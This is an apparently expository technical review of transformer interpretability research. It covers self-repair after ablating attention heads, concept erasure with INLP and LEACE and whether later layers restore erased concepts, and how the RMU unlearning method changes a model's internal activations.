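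Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this figure as rough, which is reasonable because they used only the tokens where each head contributed most. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, since dividing the normalisation repair by the direct effect can give absurdly large ratios. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. The summary of their results describes the figure as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect. If later components restored 60% of a head's direct effect in total, 30% of the direct effect would be half of the repair.

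A model without normalisation would avoid the problem. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and Schaeffer (2025) removed it from every size of GPT-2 with only a small loss of accuracy. Cross-entropy loss rose by 0.03 for the largest model. In these models, direct logit attribution gives each component's exact direct effect because there is no scaling to approximate. Ablating heads in them would show how much repair comes from other components alone.

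A similar side effect occurs inside attention heads. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls it attention self-repair. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose a head gives 45% of its attention to each of two earlier positions that hold nearly the same content, and 10% to the remaining text. If a researcher blocks attention to one of the two, the other's share rises to 82%, so the head's total attention to that content falls only from 90% to 82%. Methods that estimate importance from very small changes in attention scores can therefore miss both positions, although the head depends on what they hold.

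### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons behind anti-erasure in the last MLP layer of several models. In Pythia-160M, they ablated L10H11, a head just before that layer, and selected the tokens on which the layer restored the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that restored the most had been lowering the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole was usually raising that logit, so measuring the whole layer would not have revealed any erasure.

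A few neurons account for a surprisingly large share of the compensation. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 in more than 40% of cases. The most helpful neurons are often erasers, although in the Llama experiment only the top-ranked neuron typically had a negative direct effect before the head was removed. Lower-ranked neurons may have restored the logit by adding support.

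Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer changed their contributions by small amounts, some up and some down, and these changes largely cancelled out. Because some changes offset others, the top neurons' shares of the layer's repair can add up to more than 100%.

The neurons involved also vary with the text. Rushing and Nanda listed the ten most helpful neurons for each of the tokens where L10H11 received the most repair, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. This is evidence against a dedicated set of repair neurons. It fits better with many specialised neurons that each suppress certain predictions, such as the suppression neurons in GPT-2, and become less active when those predictions weaken.

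In these experiments, Rushing and Nanda identified erasers by their effect on a logit, which is a looser test than the one Janiak and colleagues applied to L0H2 in GELU-4L. A neuron passes if it lowers the "baseball" logit when an earlier head has raised it, even if the neuron's output does not cancel the head's vector in the residual stream. Some of these neurons may therefore perform output suppression without internal erasure. It is also unclear how many are depletion neurons, because Rushing and Nanda did not sort them by the angle between their input and output weights.

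### Added support or released opposition

In GPT-2 Small, the negative heads account for 39% of self-repair on the IOI task, and backup heads provide much of the remainder. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether the backup heads' response keeps the answer correct. Removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response causes part of the repair. This drop was about half the growth in their direct effect, perhaps because other components compensated while the backup heads were held fixed.

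The response is also specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues removed a chosen set of three heads and scored every other head by how much more it mattered afterwards. When they removed the name movers, a known backup head outscored a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. For comparison, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that lay at similar depths and disturbed the model about as much when removed. With those sets, the backup heads outscored other heads only 40% of the time, slightly less often than by chance. Normalisation does not explain the result, since the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the normalisation factor was held fixed.

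The evidence is less clear outside this circuit. The score agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests across four types of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, however, the highest-scoring heads completed partial descriptions of induction circuits better than randomly chosen heads did.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that later components already oppose the earlier one in the intact model, so self-repair is ablation releasing that opposition rather than a reaction to damage. In the experiments, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, then gradually moved these core neurons from their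 value on one statement towards their value on the other.

They describe the neuron's setting with a number $\lambda$, which is 1 at its normal value, 0 halfway between the two statements and −1 at the other statement's value. For a later unit $r$ (a neuron or one direction of a head's or MLP's output), the contribution to the correct verdict was approximately

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

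The researchers found that later units responded gradually. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would instead give a flat line and then a sudden rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and the slope was negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the contributions at two settings in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

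One neuron in Gemma 2 has a negative slope, meaning that it pushes against whichever verdict the core neurons favour. With the core neurons at their normal values, it changed the correct verdict's lead by −2.1, summed over the true and false statements. With the core neurons at the opposite values, where they favour the wrong verdict, it changed the lead by +1.1. Patrawala and colleagues saw a similar reversal between neighbouring layers. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped opposing that output and produced output that pointed partly the same way. The effect was strongest in early layers.

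But a negative slope alone does not distinguish erasers from backups. Suppose $\lambda$ runs from 1 for an intact early component to 0 for an ablated one. The eraser in the toy example then contributes $-0.7\lambda$ and the backup contributes $0.7 - 0.7\lambda$. Both have a slope of $-0.7$, and only the constant differs. The straight lines are good evidence that compensation is gradual, but they do not show that every compensating component opposed the signal beforehand. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the method could test ten heads, and seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured already contributed a combined 0.57 in favour of the correct name in the intact model, so their growth looks more like added support than an end to earlier opposition.

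The researchers also checked normalisation in three of the four models, where it explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units they examined. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because setting a neuron to the opposite value, or beyond it, does not shorten the residual stream as deleting a head's output does, and the researchers say their check does not apply to deletions. The experiments also covered just one task, one position in the prompt, and later units whose output weights relate to words for truth or falsity.

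### Dropout as an explanation

Self-repair is puzzling because attention heads are never ablated in normal use, so maintaining backups for them would seem to waste capacity.

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout had caused them. During training, dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. GPT-2's developers used it at a rate of 10%. But dropout is not necessary for self-repair, because the DeepMind model that showed the Hydra effect was trained without dropout or any method that skips whole layers at random. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in Llama 7B, whose developers do not report using dropout.

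Dropout could still increase the amount of compensation. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained language models with and without dropout. MEND, a method for editing facts, was slightly more successful on BERT models trained without dropout. A second method, ReFT, showed no significant difference. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to change and might also provide backups. They did not count copies or ablate components, so this remains a hypothesis.

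Dropout might also prevent one kind of compensation. In GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, layers don't show the tendency to correct the layer before them, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link this to the models' use of dropout. A layer may be less likely to learn to cancel an earlier output if parts of that output are often missing during training. To confirm this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without dropout and measure self-repair in each.

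McGrath and colleagues offer a different suggestion, which they label as conjecture. Training updates might occasionally break a component by accident, and a network with backups would suffer less when this happens. This "natural dropout" would favor backups during training even though they are useless afterward. There is some evidence that training affects the amount of repair, whatever the reason. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on the IOI task steadily increased the repair of the name mover L9H9, until the pattern changed abruptly. This result covers only one head on one task, and the increase could come from stronger negative heads as easily as from better backups.

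### Iterative inference

Another theory, iterative inference, explains self-repair as a by-product of how the network normally works. In this theory, each layer treats the current residual stream as a provisional prediction and adjusts it to reduce its error. If several heads can make the same correction, the earliest one usually makes it, leaving nothing for the later ones to correct. When the earliest head is ablated, the error remains and a later head corrects it, without needing to detect any damage.

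The name movers and backup heads fit this description well. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so copying is something they normally do. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began copying names. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually remove or change before the backup heads read it.

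Rushing and Nanda also looked for heads that respond to signs that work has already been done. They added a head's own output to its input and ran the model again. The more they added, the less head L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium contributed. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both, so this behaviour is not general.

Studies that remove whole layers are often cited in support of the theory, but their results are evidence of self-repair only if later components change what they write. A model can also survive the loss of a layer without any compensation, because each layer contributes little. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any layer except the first barely increased a model's prediction error. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports that models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy when layers were deleted or neighbouring layers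 were swapped. Gradual refinement would explain this robustness. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes such a process, in which early layers favour common words and later layers replace them with words that suit the context.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports the same effect in models that make predictions from tables of data rather than language. When the researchers skipped, repeated or swapped layers, performance dropped and then recovered in subsequent layers. In the TabPFN models, performance usually did not recover when the change was in an early layer. Iterative inference would predict this if early layers prepare information that no later layer can produce.

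The theory also leaves some findings unexplained. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that later layers did not repair the loss of induction heads or of heads that carry information about the previous token, though they did not test this systematically. Some tasks need several heads to act in sequence, and a later layer cannot easily repeat the whole sequence. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of a model do not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. This is consistent with those layers making separate small corrections to the output, but it also suggests that they could not rebuild a complicated computation interrupted by an ablation.

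### Side effects of unnatural activations

Some self-repair may have no function. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and training doesn't teach the network to respond sensibly to such a state. Rushing and Nanda assumed that the models they studied had learned to repair themselves, until they found that normalisation contributes to the effect simply by dividing by a smaller number. They suspect that other apparent cases of repair have similar explanations. To make such artefacts less likely, they advise researchers to avoid zero ablation, hold the normalisation factor fixed, or change only the path between two components.

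Language models do encounter one kind of damage in practice, corrupted input, because real text contains errors. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) investigates how they recover from it. Training on imperfect text could well teach this recovery, but that would not necessarily help a model compensate for a missing attention head.

No single explanation covers all the evidence. Normalisation repair is a side effect. Anti-erasure needs no separate explanation, because any component that responds to a signal by opposing it will oppose less when the signal is gone, but why training produces such components still needs explaining. Backup heads are the hardest to explain as a side effect. They still respond when researchers hold normalisation fixed, and equally large disturbances elsewhere in the network do not produce the same response. Iterative inference explains these heads best, though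 most of the evidence comes from a single task in GPT-2 Small.

### No weights change

This compensation happens within one forward pass, the run of the network that produces one prediction, and does not change the weights. If a researcher stops ablating a head, the model processes the next prompt as it did before. If the ablation continues, later components compensate in the same way each time, and the compensation does not improve. Further training is a separate process that can restore lost abilities by changing the weights.

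Later components also cannot supply a fact that was stored only in the removed component. A backup head can restore "baseball" only if the fact is still available somewhere it can read, and anti-erasure does not restore the fact. Suppose one attention layer is the model's only source for Honus Wagner's sport and adds 1.0 to "baseball", and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the attention layer reduces both contributions to zero. This counts as 70% self-repair by the standard measure, but nothing in the model favours "baseball" over "football" any more.

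## Erasing a concept from activations, and whether the network restores it

Concept erasure removes a piece of information from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. It leaves every component in place, whereas self-repair is a response to removing one. Later layers may be able to restore the information, depending on how much of it the edit removed.

### What LEACE guarantees

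Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) keeps deleting the directions that fresh probes use until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why one deletion is rarely enough. If a model stores a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe relies on the first number, deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$. A second probe can then read the property just as well from the other number. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of binary digits has contained an odd number of 1s so far. After one deletion, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In larger pretrained models with 768-dimensional streams, even 256 deletions brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

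Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with a formula in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure. Let $X$ be the activation vector and $Z$ the label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The goal is that no linear classifier predicts $Z$ from $X$ better than a constant guess that ignores $X$, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss. They proved that this holds exactly when every entry of $X$ has zero covariance with every entry of $Z$. The covariance is

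$$\text{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(E[X_i \mid Z=j] - E[X_i]\big)$$

so the condition means that every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average output over the nouns is simply its output at the nouns' average activation. If nouns and verbs share that average, the classifier gives both the same output on average, and spreading the outputs out around a shared average cannot lower a convex loss.

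Many edits satisfy this condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the linear edit (with a constant shift) that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

$x$ is one activation vector and $\mu$ is the mean activation over the data. The whitening matrix $W$ is the pseudoinverse of the square root of the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XX}$. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, and its pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of covariances between activations and labels, and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The formula centres and whitens the activation, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from $x$.

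A two-dimensional example from the same study shows why whitening helps. The concept $z$ is either 1 or −1, the first coordinate is also 1 or −1 but independent of $z$, and the second coordinate is the sum of the two. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Concept | Original point | Second coordinate deleted | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
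| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Only the second coordinate covaries with the concept, so deleting it works, at a mean squared change of 2. But half of what it deletes is a copy of the first coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept. With the concept written as a single number, the covariances are

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

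and the formula subtracts $x_2 - x_1$ from the second coordinate. That difference is exactly $z$, so the mean squared change is only 1. The erasure in this example is complete, because points with different concepts have become identical.

In real models, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a probe could still identify the categories better than by guessing.

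When LEACE erases gender from a model's representations, it gives women and men the same average across the whole dataset, but female surgeons and male surgeons can still have different averages. In an experiment on BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance after the erasure. A classifier for the person's profession remained nearly as accurate, at 77.3% compared with 79.3% before. The typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised a given profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was refitted on the edited representations.

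### Recovery in later layers of BERT

LEACE's guarantee applies to the activations at the layer where the researcher uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) was the earliest systematic test of what happens after erasure. It used INLP to remove properties from BERT and measured how well BERT still predicted words.

The first experiment edited BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted left visible in the text. Removing the directions that encode 12 coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing as many random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT therefore depends on this information, or on something closely tied to it. A probe could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions.

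To test for recovery, the researchers removed a property at one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and trained a new probe on each of them. Most of the information about parts of speech came back if enough layers remained. When they removed it at any of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers dropped by only 6 to 13 percentage points compared with the intact model. When they removed it in the second part of the network, the drop was 17 to 46 points.

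The result changed when Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training. After they removed part-of-speech information at layer 2, probes on later layers had accuracies between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common category. One explanation is that later layers can recover the part of speech from a visible word, which largely determines it, but not from a mask. But later layers should still be able to use the surrounding words, and recovery was better after removal at higher layers. Elazar and colleagues did not explain this pattern.

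These figures are also hard to interpret because INLP deletes so much. A later layer may fail to restore a property because the edit damaged something else that the layer needs. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore proposes replacing INLP with more precise erasers. The LEACE researchers had already used their own method to repeat the single-layer edits on BERT's parts of speech. Erasure with LEACE had little effect on word prediction until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP did the most damage at layer 6. The small effect in early layers fits with later layers restoring the property, but BERT might also not need the property until the later layers. The experiment measured only predictions, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

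### Editing every layer

If later layers restore a concept, a researcher can erase it again at each of them, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations in all later layers, so an eraser fitted to the intact model may not work on them. *LEACE* therefore fits the erasers one layer at a time, starting with the input to the first layer, and fits each one to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. INLP can't be used this way because it deletes so many dimensions that applying it at every layer reduces the model's output to gibberish.

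They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and as many to test the result. The table gives prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. In the control condition, they erased random subspaces of the same size. The last column gives the error of a baseline that predicts tokens from how common they are, ignoring context.

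| Model | No edit | Random erasure | Parts of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

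Random erasure had little effect, so the models do rely heavily on something that LEACE removed. But three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than the baseline that ignores context. Losing information about which words are nouns and verbs should not do that to a model that can still use the surrounding words. Some of the decline in performance must come from damage to other information, or from activations so unusual that later layers respond badly to them. The second explanation has some support, because in some models the edited activations grew without limit at certain layers until the researchers blended LEACE with a simpler projection.

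The experiment also did not measure how much of the concept each layer had restored before the next eraser removed it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) partly checked for this by probing the encoder's last layer after scrubbing syntactic information from translation and parsing models. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes a much simpler edit, deleting a single direction linked to one behaviour of a language model, but repeats it at all 80 layers because later layers could restore the direction after an edit at only one. The behaviour still survived in 9 completions in one test and 5 in another.

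### How an erased concept can return

After an edit, later layers can access the input only through the residual stream, so they could not restore a concept if the edit had removed all information about it at every position. If a probe detects the concept again in a later layer, some trace of it must have survived the edit, and it is important to find out where.

The concept may have survived in the same vector in a nonlinear form. Suppose a model represents nouns as $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ and verbs as $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. Both classes average $(0, 0)$, so LEACE would change nothing. A straight line can still classify three of the four points correctly, which is consistent with LEACE's guarantee because accuracy is not a convex loss. Two ReLU neurons, one reading $x_1 + x_2$ and the other $-x_1 - x_2$, can then together add 2 along a third direction for every noun and 0 for every verb,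 so a linear probe after that layer can tell the two apart. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar case of four points that a curved boundary still separates after LEACE.

A network trained with the eraser in place may learn to store a concept this way. *LEACE* left open whether training could get around an eraser by encoding a concept non-linearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a toy model trained with an eraser that was refitted every 10 steps. A trace of the concept survives in a code that a linear output layer cannot read. The code mixes the concept with other features of the input, as in the noun and verb example, and the network has to convert it back to a linear form before such a layer can use it. A model that meets the eraser only after training has had no chance to learn this, so any recovery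 depends on weights learned for other purposes.

One of Jiang's runs comes close to showing such a recovery in a finished model. The network was a small Mamba model, which uses recurrence instead of attention, trained to track whether the number of 1s was odd or even. After INLP removed 23 directions at the last of its four layers, a new linear probe scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, yet the model still solved the task as well as before. Only the final normalisation and the output layer came after the edit. Normalisation is nonlinear, so it may have made the answer readable again, but nobody has confirmed this, and the result appeared in only one run.

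*MANCE* (2026) surveys several non-linear erasers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a method that can bring non-linear probes close to chance, but the concept becomes harder to recover only as the method keeps fewer dimensions. An eraser that protects against one type of non-linear classifier often fails against another. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can defeat every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless its designer knows in detail how the data are generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

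Erased information can also return from other positions in the text. Elazar and colleagues did not edit the special tokens that BERT places at the start and end of its input. An attention head in a later layer could have copied information about the words from these tokens, but the researchers did not test whether any head did.

Editing every position may not be enough if the eraser removes the concept only on average. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) found that an erased concept recovered in AION-1, a trained model that represents each galaxy with 585 tokens. They averaged the tokens and used a linear probe to predict how spread out the galaxy's light is. After the first of 12 blocks, the probe explained 90.3% of the variance, and LEACE reduced this to zero. Immediately after the second block's attention step,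 a probe explained 90.9%, almost the same as the 91.2% without any edit.

A simple case shows how attention could restore an erased concept. If one token holds $z$ along some direction and another holds $-z$, their average contains no trace of $z$, but a head that attends mostly to the first token will write $z$ wherever it sends its output. Zhang and colleagues do not establish that this happened in AION-1, and non-linear traces within each token could have produced the same result. However the concept was restored, the restored version did not fully replace the original. A probe for redshift, a measure of a galaxy's distance, explained 91.8% of the variance at the end of the intact encoder and 86.5% after the edit. A control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered the figure by only 1.1 points. A concept can therefore be as readable as before even though later layers can make less use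 of it.

Later layers may also recompute the concept from the evidence that earlier layers used. In BERT, a layer that can still identify the word "the" can compute that it is a determiner. This is another case of information about the concept surviving the edit, since the word's identity is still in the stream. It is harder to prevent in practice, because one would have to erase the word's identity, which the model uses for almost everything else.

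*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) reports an analogous effect in model merging, which adds the weight changes from two fine-tuned models to the original model. The merged model's activations contain an interaction term, the part that is not simply the sum of the two separate changes. When Zhu subtracted this term at one layer, later layers rebuilt it to 99% of its original length and in nearly the same direction, because everything needed to compute it was still present. Only removal close to the output had a lasting effect. This depth pattern resembles what Elazar and colleagues found in BERT with visible words, although an interaction term is not a concept like part of speech.

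A researcher could tell these routes apart by training a non-linear probe on each edited position, then blocking attention to other positions and checking whether the concept still returns. These studies of recovery do not combine the two tests, so their evidence that concepts return is stronger than their evidence of how they return.

### When an internal eraser follows an outside one

Some of a network's own components also remove information, and an outside edit changes their input. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental result.

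Suppose the stream contains 5 along a direction $u$ when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A later component normally writes −4 along $u$ when the concept is present, which leaves 1. A researcher now sets the amount along $u$ to zero just before that component. The outcome depends on what makes the component respond:

| The internal eraser responds to | Present, no edit | Present, after the edit | Absent, after the edit |
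|---|---|---|---|
| The amount along $u$ | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| A correlated cue | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |

If the internal eraser reads $u$, it writes nothing, as in anti-erasure, and the outside edit succeeds. If it responds to a correlated cue that the edit left in place, it still writes a negative amount along $u$. A new probe can then read the concept perfectly, with its sign reversed. The difference between present and absent is now 4, compared with 1 in the intact model after the eraser had acted, so the outside edit has made the concept easier to read. A probe trained on the intact model, with its threshold at 0.5, would label every text as lacking the concept.

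Many components probably combine both kinds of input. If an internal eraser writes $-(\alpha x + \beta c)$, where $x$ is the amount along $u$ and $c$ is the strength of the cue, it still writes $-\beta c$ when $x$ is set to zero. With $x = c = 5$, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the intact model ends up with 1 along $u$ and the edited one with −1.

Evidence from GELU-4L suggests that the reversed remainder can be small. When the layer-2 heads couldn't read L0H2's output, they still removed roughly 9% of it in response to something else. Deleting the output from the stream as well would therefore leave about −9% of it. The remainder could be larger for L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, because the head's attention to "Mary" depends on more than the "Mary" direction. The head would probably keep suppressing that name after an edit removed the direction.

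LEACE is less likely to cause a sign reversal than deleting a single direction, which leaves correlated cues in other directions untouched. After LEACE, every linear function of the edited vector has the same average in each class, so a component can respond to the concept only through non-linear traces or other positions. Later layers can use the same traces and positions to restore a concept with its usual sign.

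No published experiment seems to apply a concept eraser before a known internal eraser and then check the sign with a new probe. The nearest evidence is in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which gave each later unit's straight line separate intercepts for true and false statements, to allow for information that the unit does not get from the core neurons. This raised the share of variance explained from 0.50–0.76 to 0.82–0.91, depending on the model. Later units therefore combine the main signal with other evidence, as the mixed case assumes. But the experiment changed a few neurons rather than erasing a concept, and it measured effects on the verdict rather than what a probe could read.

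Patrawala and colleagues saw a reversal in sign between neighbouring layers, which is evidence against the idea that a component restores an erased concept by writing partly in the direction of an output it can no longer read. Such a component would restore the concept with its original sign.

The result also depends on whether the edit changes the stream itself or only a copy. The concept scrubbing experiments edited the normalised copy of the stream that each block reads. An internal eraser triggered by $u$ in that copy would stay inactive, and the stream would keep the full 5. More of the concept would then reach the end of the network than in the intact model, where only 1 remains. Later blocks could not read the concept linearly from their scrubbed inputs, but the unembedding could.

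Fitting the erasers in sequence helps for a related reason. Suppose the internal eraser removes the concept completely in the intact model, so that 5 − 5 = 0. An outside eraser fitted to a later layer of that model would leave $u$ alone, because there would be no covariance along it. If an earlier outside edit had already set the component along $u$ to zero and the internal eraser still subtracted 5 in response to a cue, the later eraser would not remove the resulting −5. An eraser fitted to the edited activations would.

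## What the RMU unlearning method changes inside a model

Concept erasers such as LEACE edit activations while a model runs. Most unlearning methods change the weights instead, so anyone who copies the model also copies the change. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the weights of a few layers until those layers scramble the activations on unwanted text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a set of questions for testing it. Their unlearned models are small and old by late-2026 standards, but the team released them with the code, and other researchers have since examined what RMU does inside them.

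### A loss on activations

Before training, RMU fixes a layer $\ell$ and a random vector $u$ of length one. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h'_\ell - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h'_\ell - h_\ell\|^2$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ in the model under training, and $h_\ell$ is the stream at the same point in the original model. Both terms are averages over tokens. The first is the forget loss, which pulls the stream on hazardous text towards $u$ multiplied by a number $c$. The second is the retain loss, which keeps the stream on harmless text close to what it was, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

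Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and at layer 15 in Yi-34B. They updated only the MLP weights of that layer and the two before it. They used biology papers and GitHub passages about hacking as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. Harmless text closer to the hazardous subjects worked less well, since it could teach the model the same material again.

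The forget loss asks for more than the addition of a random vector. Because $u$ has length one, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\|h - c\,u\|^2 = (h \cdot u - c)^2 + \|h_\perp\|^2$$

where $h_\perp$ is everything in the stream at right angles to $u$. Suppose the stream is $(2, 3)$, $u$ is $(1, 0)$ and $c$ is 10. The loss is $64 + 9 = 73$. Adding 8 along $u$ gives $(10, 3)$ and lowers the loss to 9. To reach zero, the model would also have to cancel the 3, which would be a learned form of internal erasure. When $c$ is large compared with the stream, the first part dominates, and training can remove most of the loss without cancelling anything.

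The size of the vector seems to matter more than its direction. CUT, an earlier version of the method, steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that its success came from making the activations larger, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a meaningful direction works too. When the target was a vector associated with truthfulness, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still unlearned and also did better on a test of truthful answers.

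### Scores before and after

The WMDP benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a step towards it. Guessing scores 25%. MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, measures how much general knowledge the model keeps after unlearning.

| Model | Biosecurity (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
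|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU brought both hazardous scores close to the level of random guessing and lowered the MMLU score by at most two points. On Zephyr-7B, the most effective of three rival methods lowered the biosecurity score only to 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score by about seven points. Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, as it should have, because the researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry.

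The overall MMLU score hides some damage to neighbouring subjects. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology and from 65% to 45% in computer security, but by only about five points in college biology. RMU therefore seems to respond to a topic as a whole rather than to particular dangerous facts, as one would expect from training that contrasts hazardous papers with general Wikipedia articles.

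Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to pick the right answer from the unlearned models' activations. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. This evidence is weak because a probe can detect only what the model computes on that run. If later layers hold some of the knowledge but receive scrambled input, they will not produce the answer, and the probe will find nothing even though those layers' weights are unchanged. RMU leaves 29 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers unchanged. Li and colleagues also conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and found that further training on hacking texts restored the cybersecurity score.

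### A large vector in hazardous contexts

In 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai examined the unlearned Zephyr-7B in what they describe as an informal note based on a few days' exploration. On hazardous prompts, the activations of the original and unlearned models diverged sharply just after layer 7, where RMU applies its loss, and the norm of the residual stream jumped at the same point. They concluded that RMU mostly works by adding a large vector to the residual stream in hazardous contexts and doing nothing otherwise. This model has two such vectors, one for biology and one for cybersecurity.

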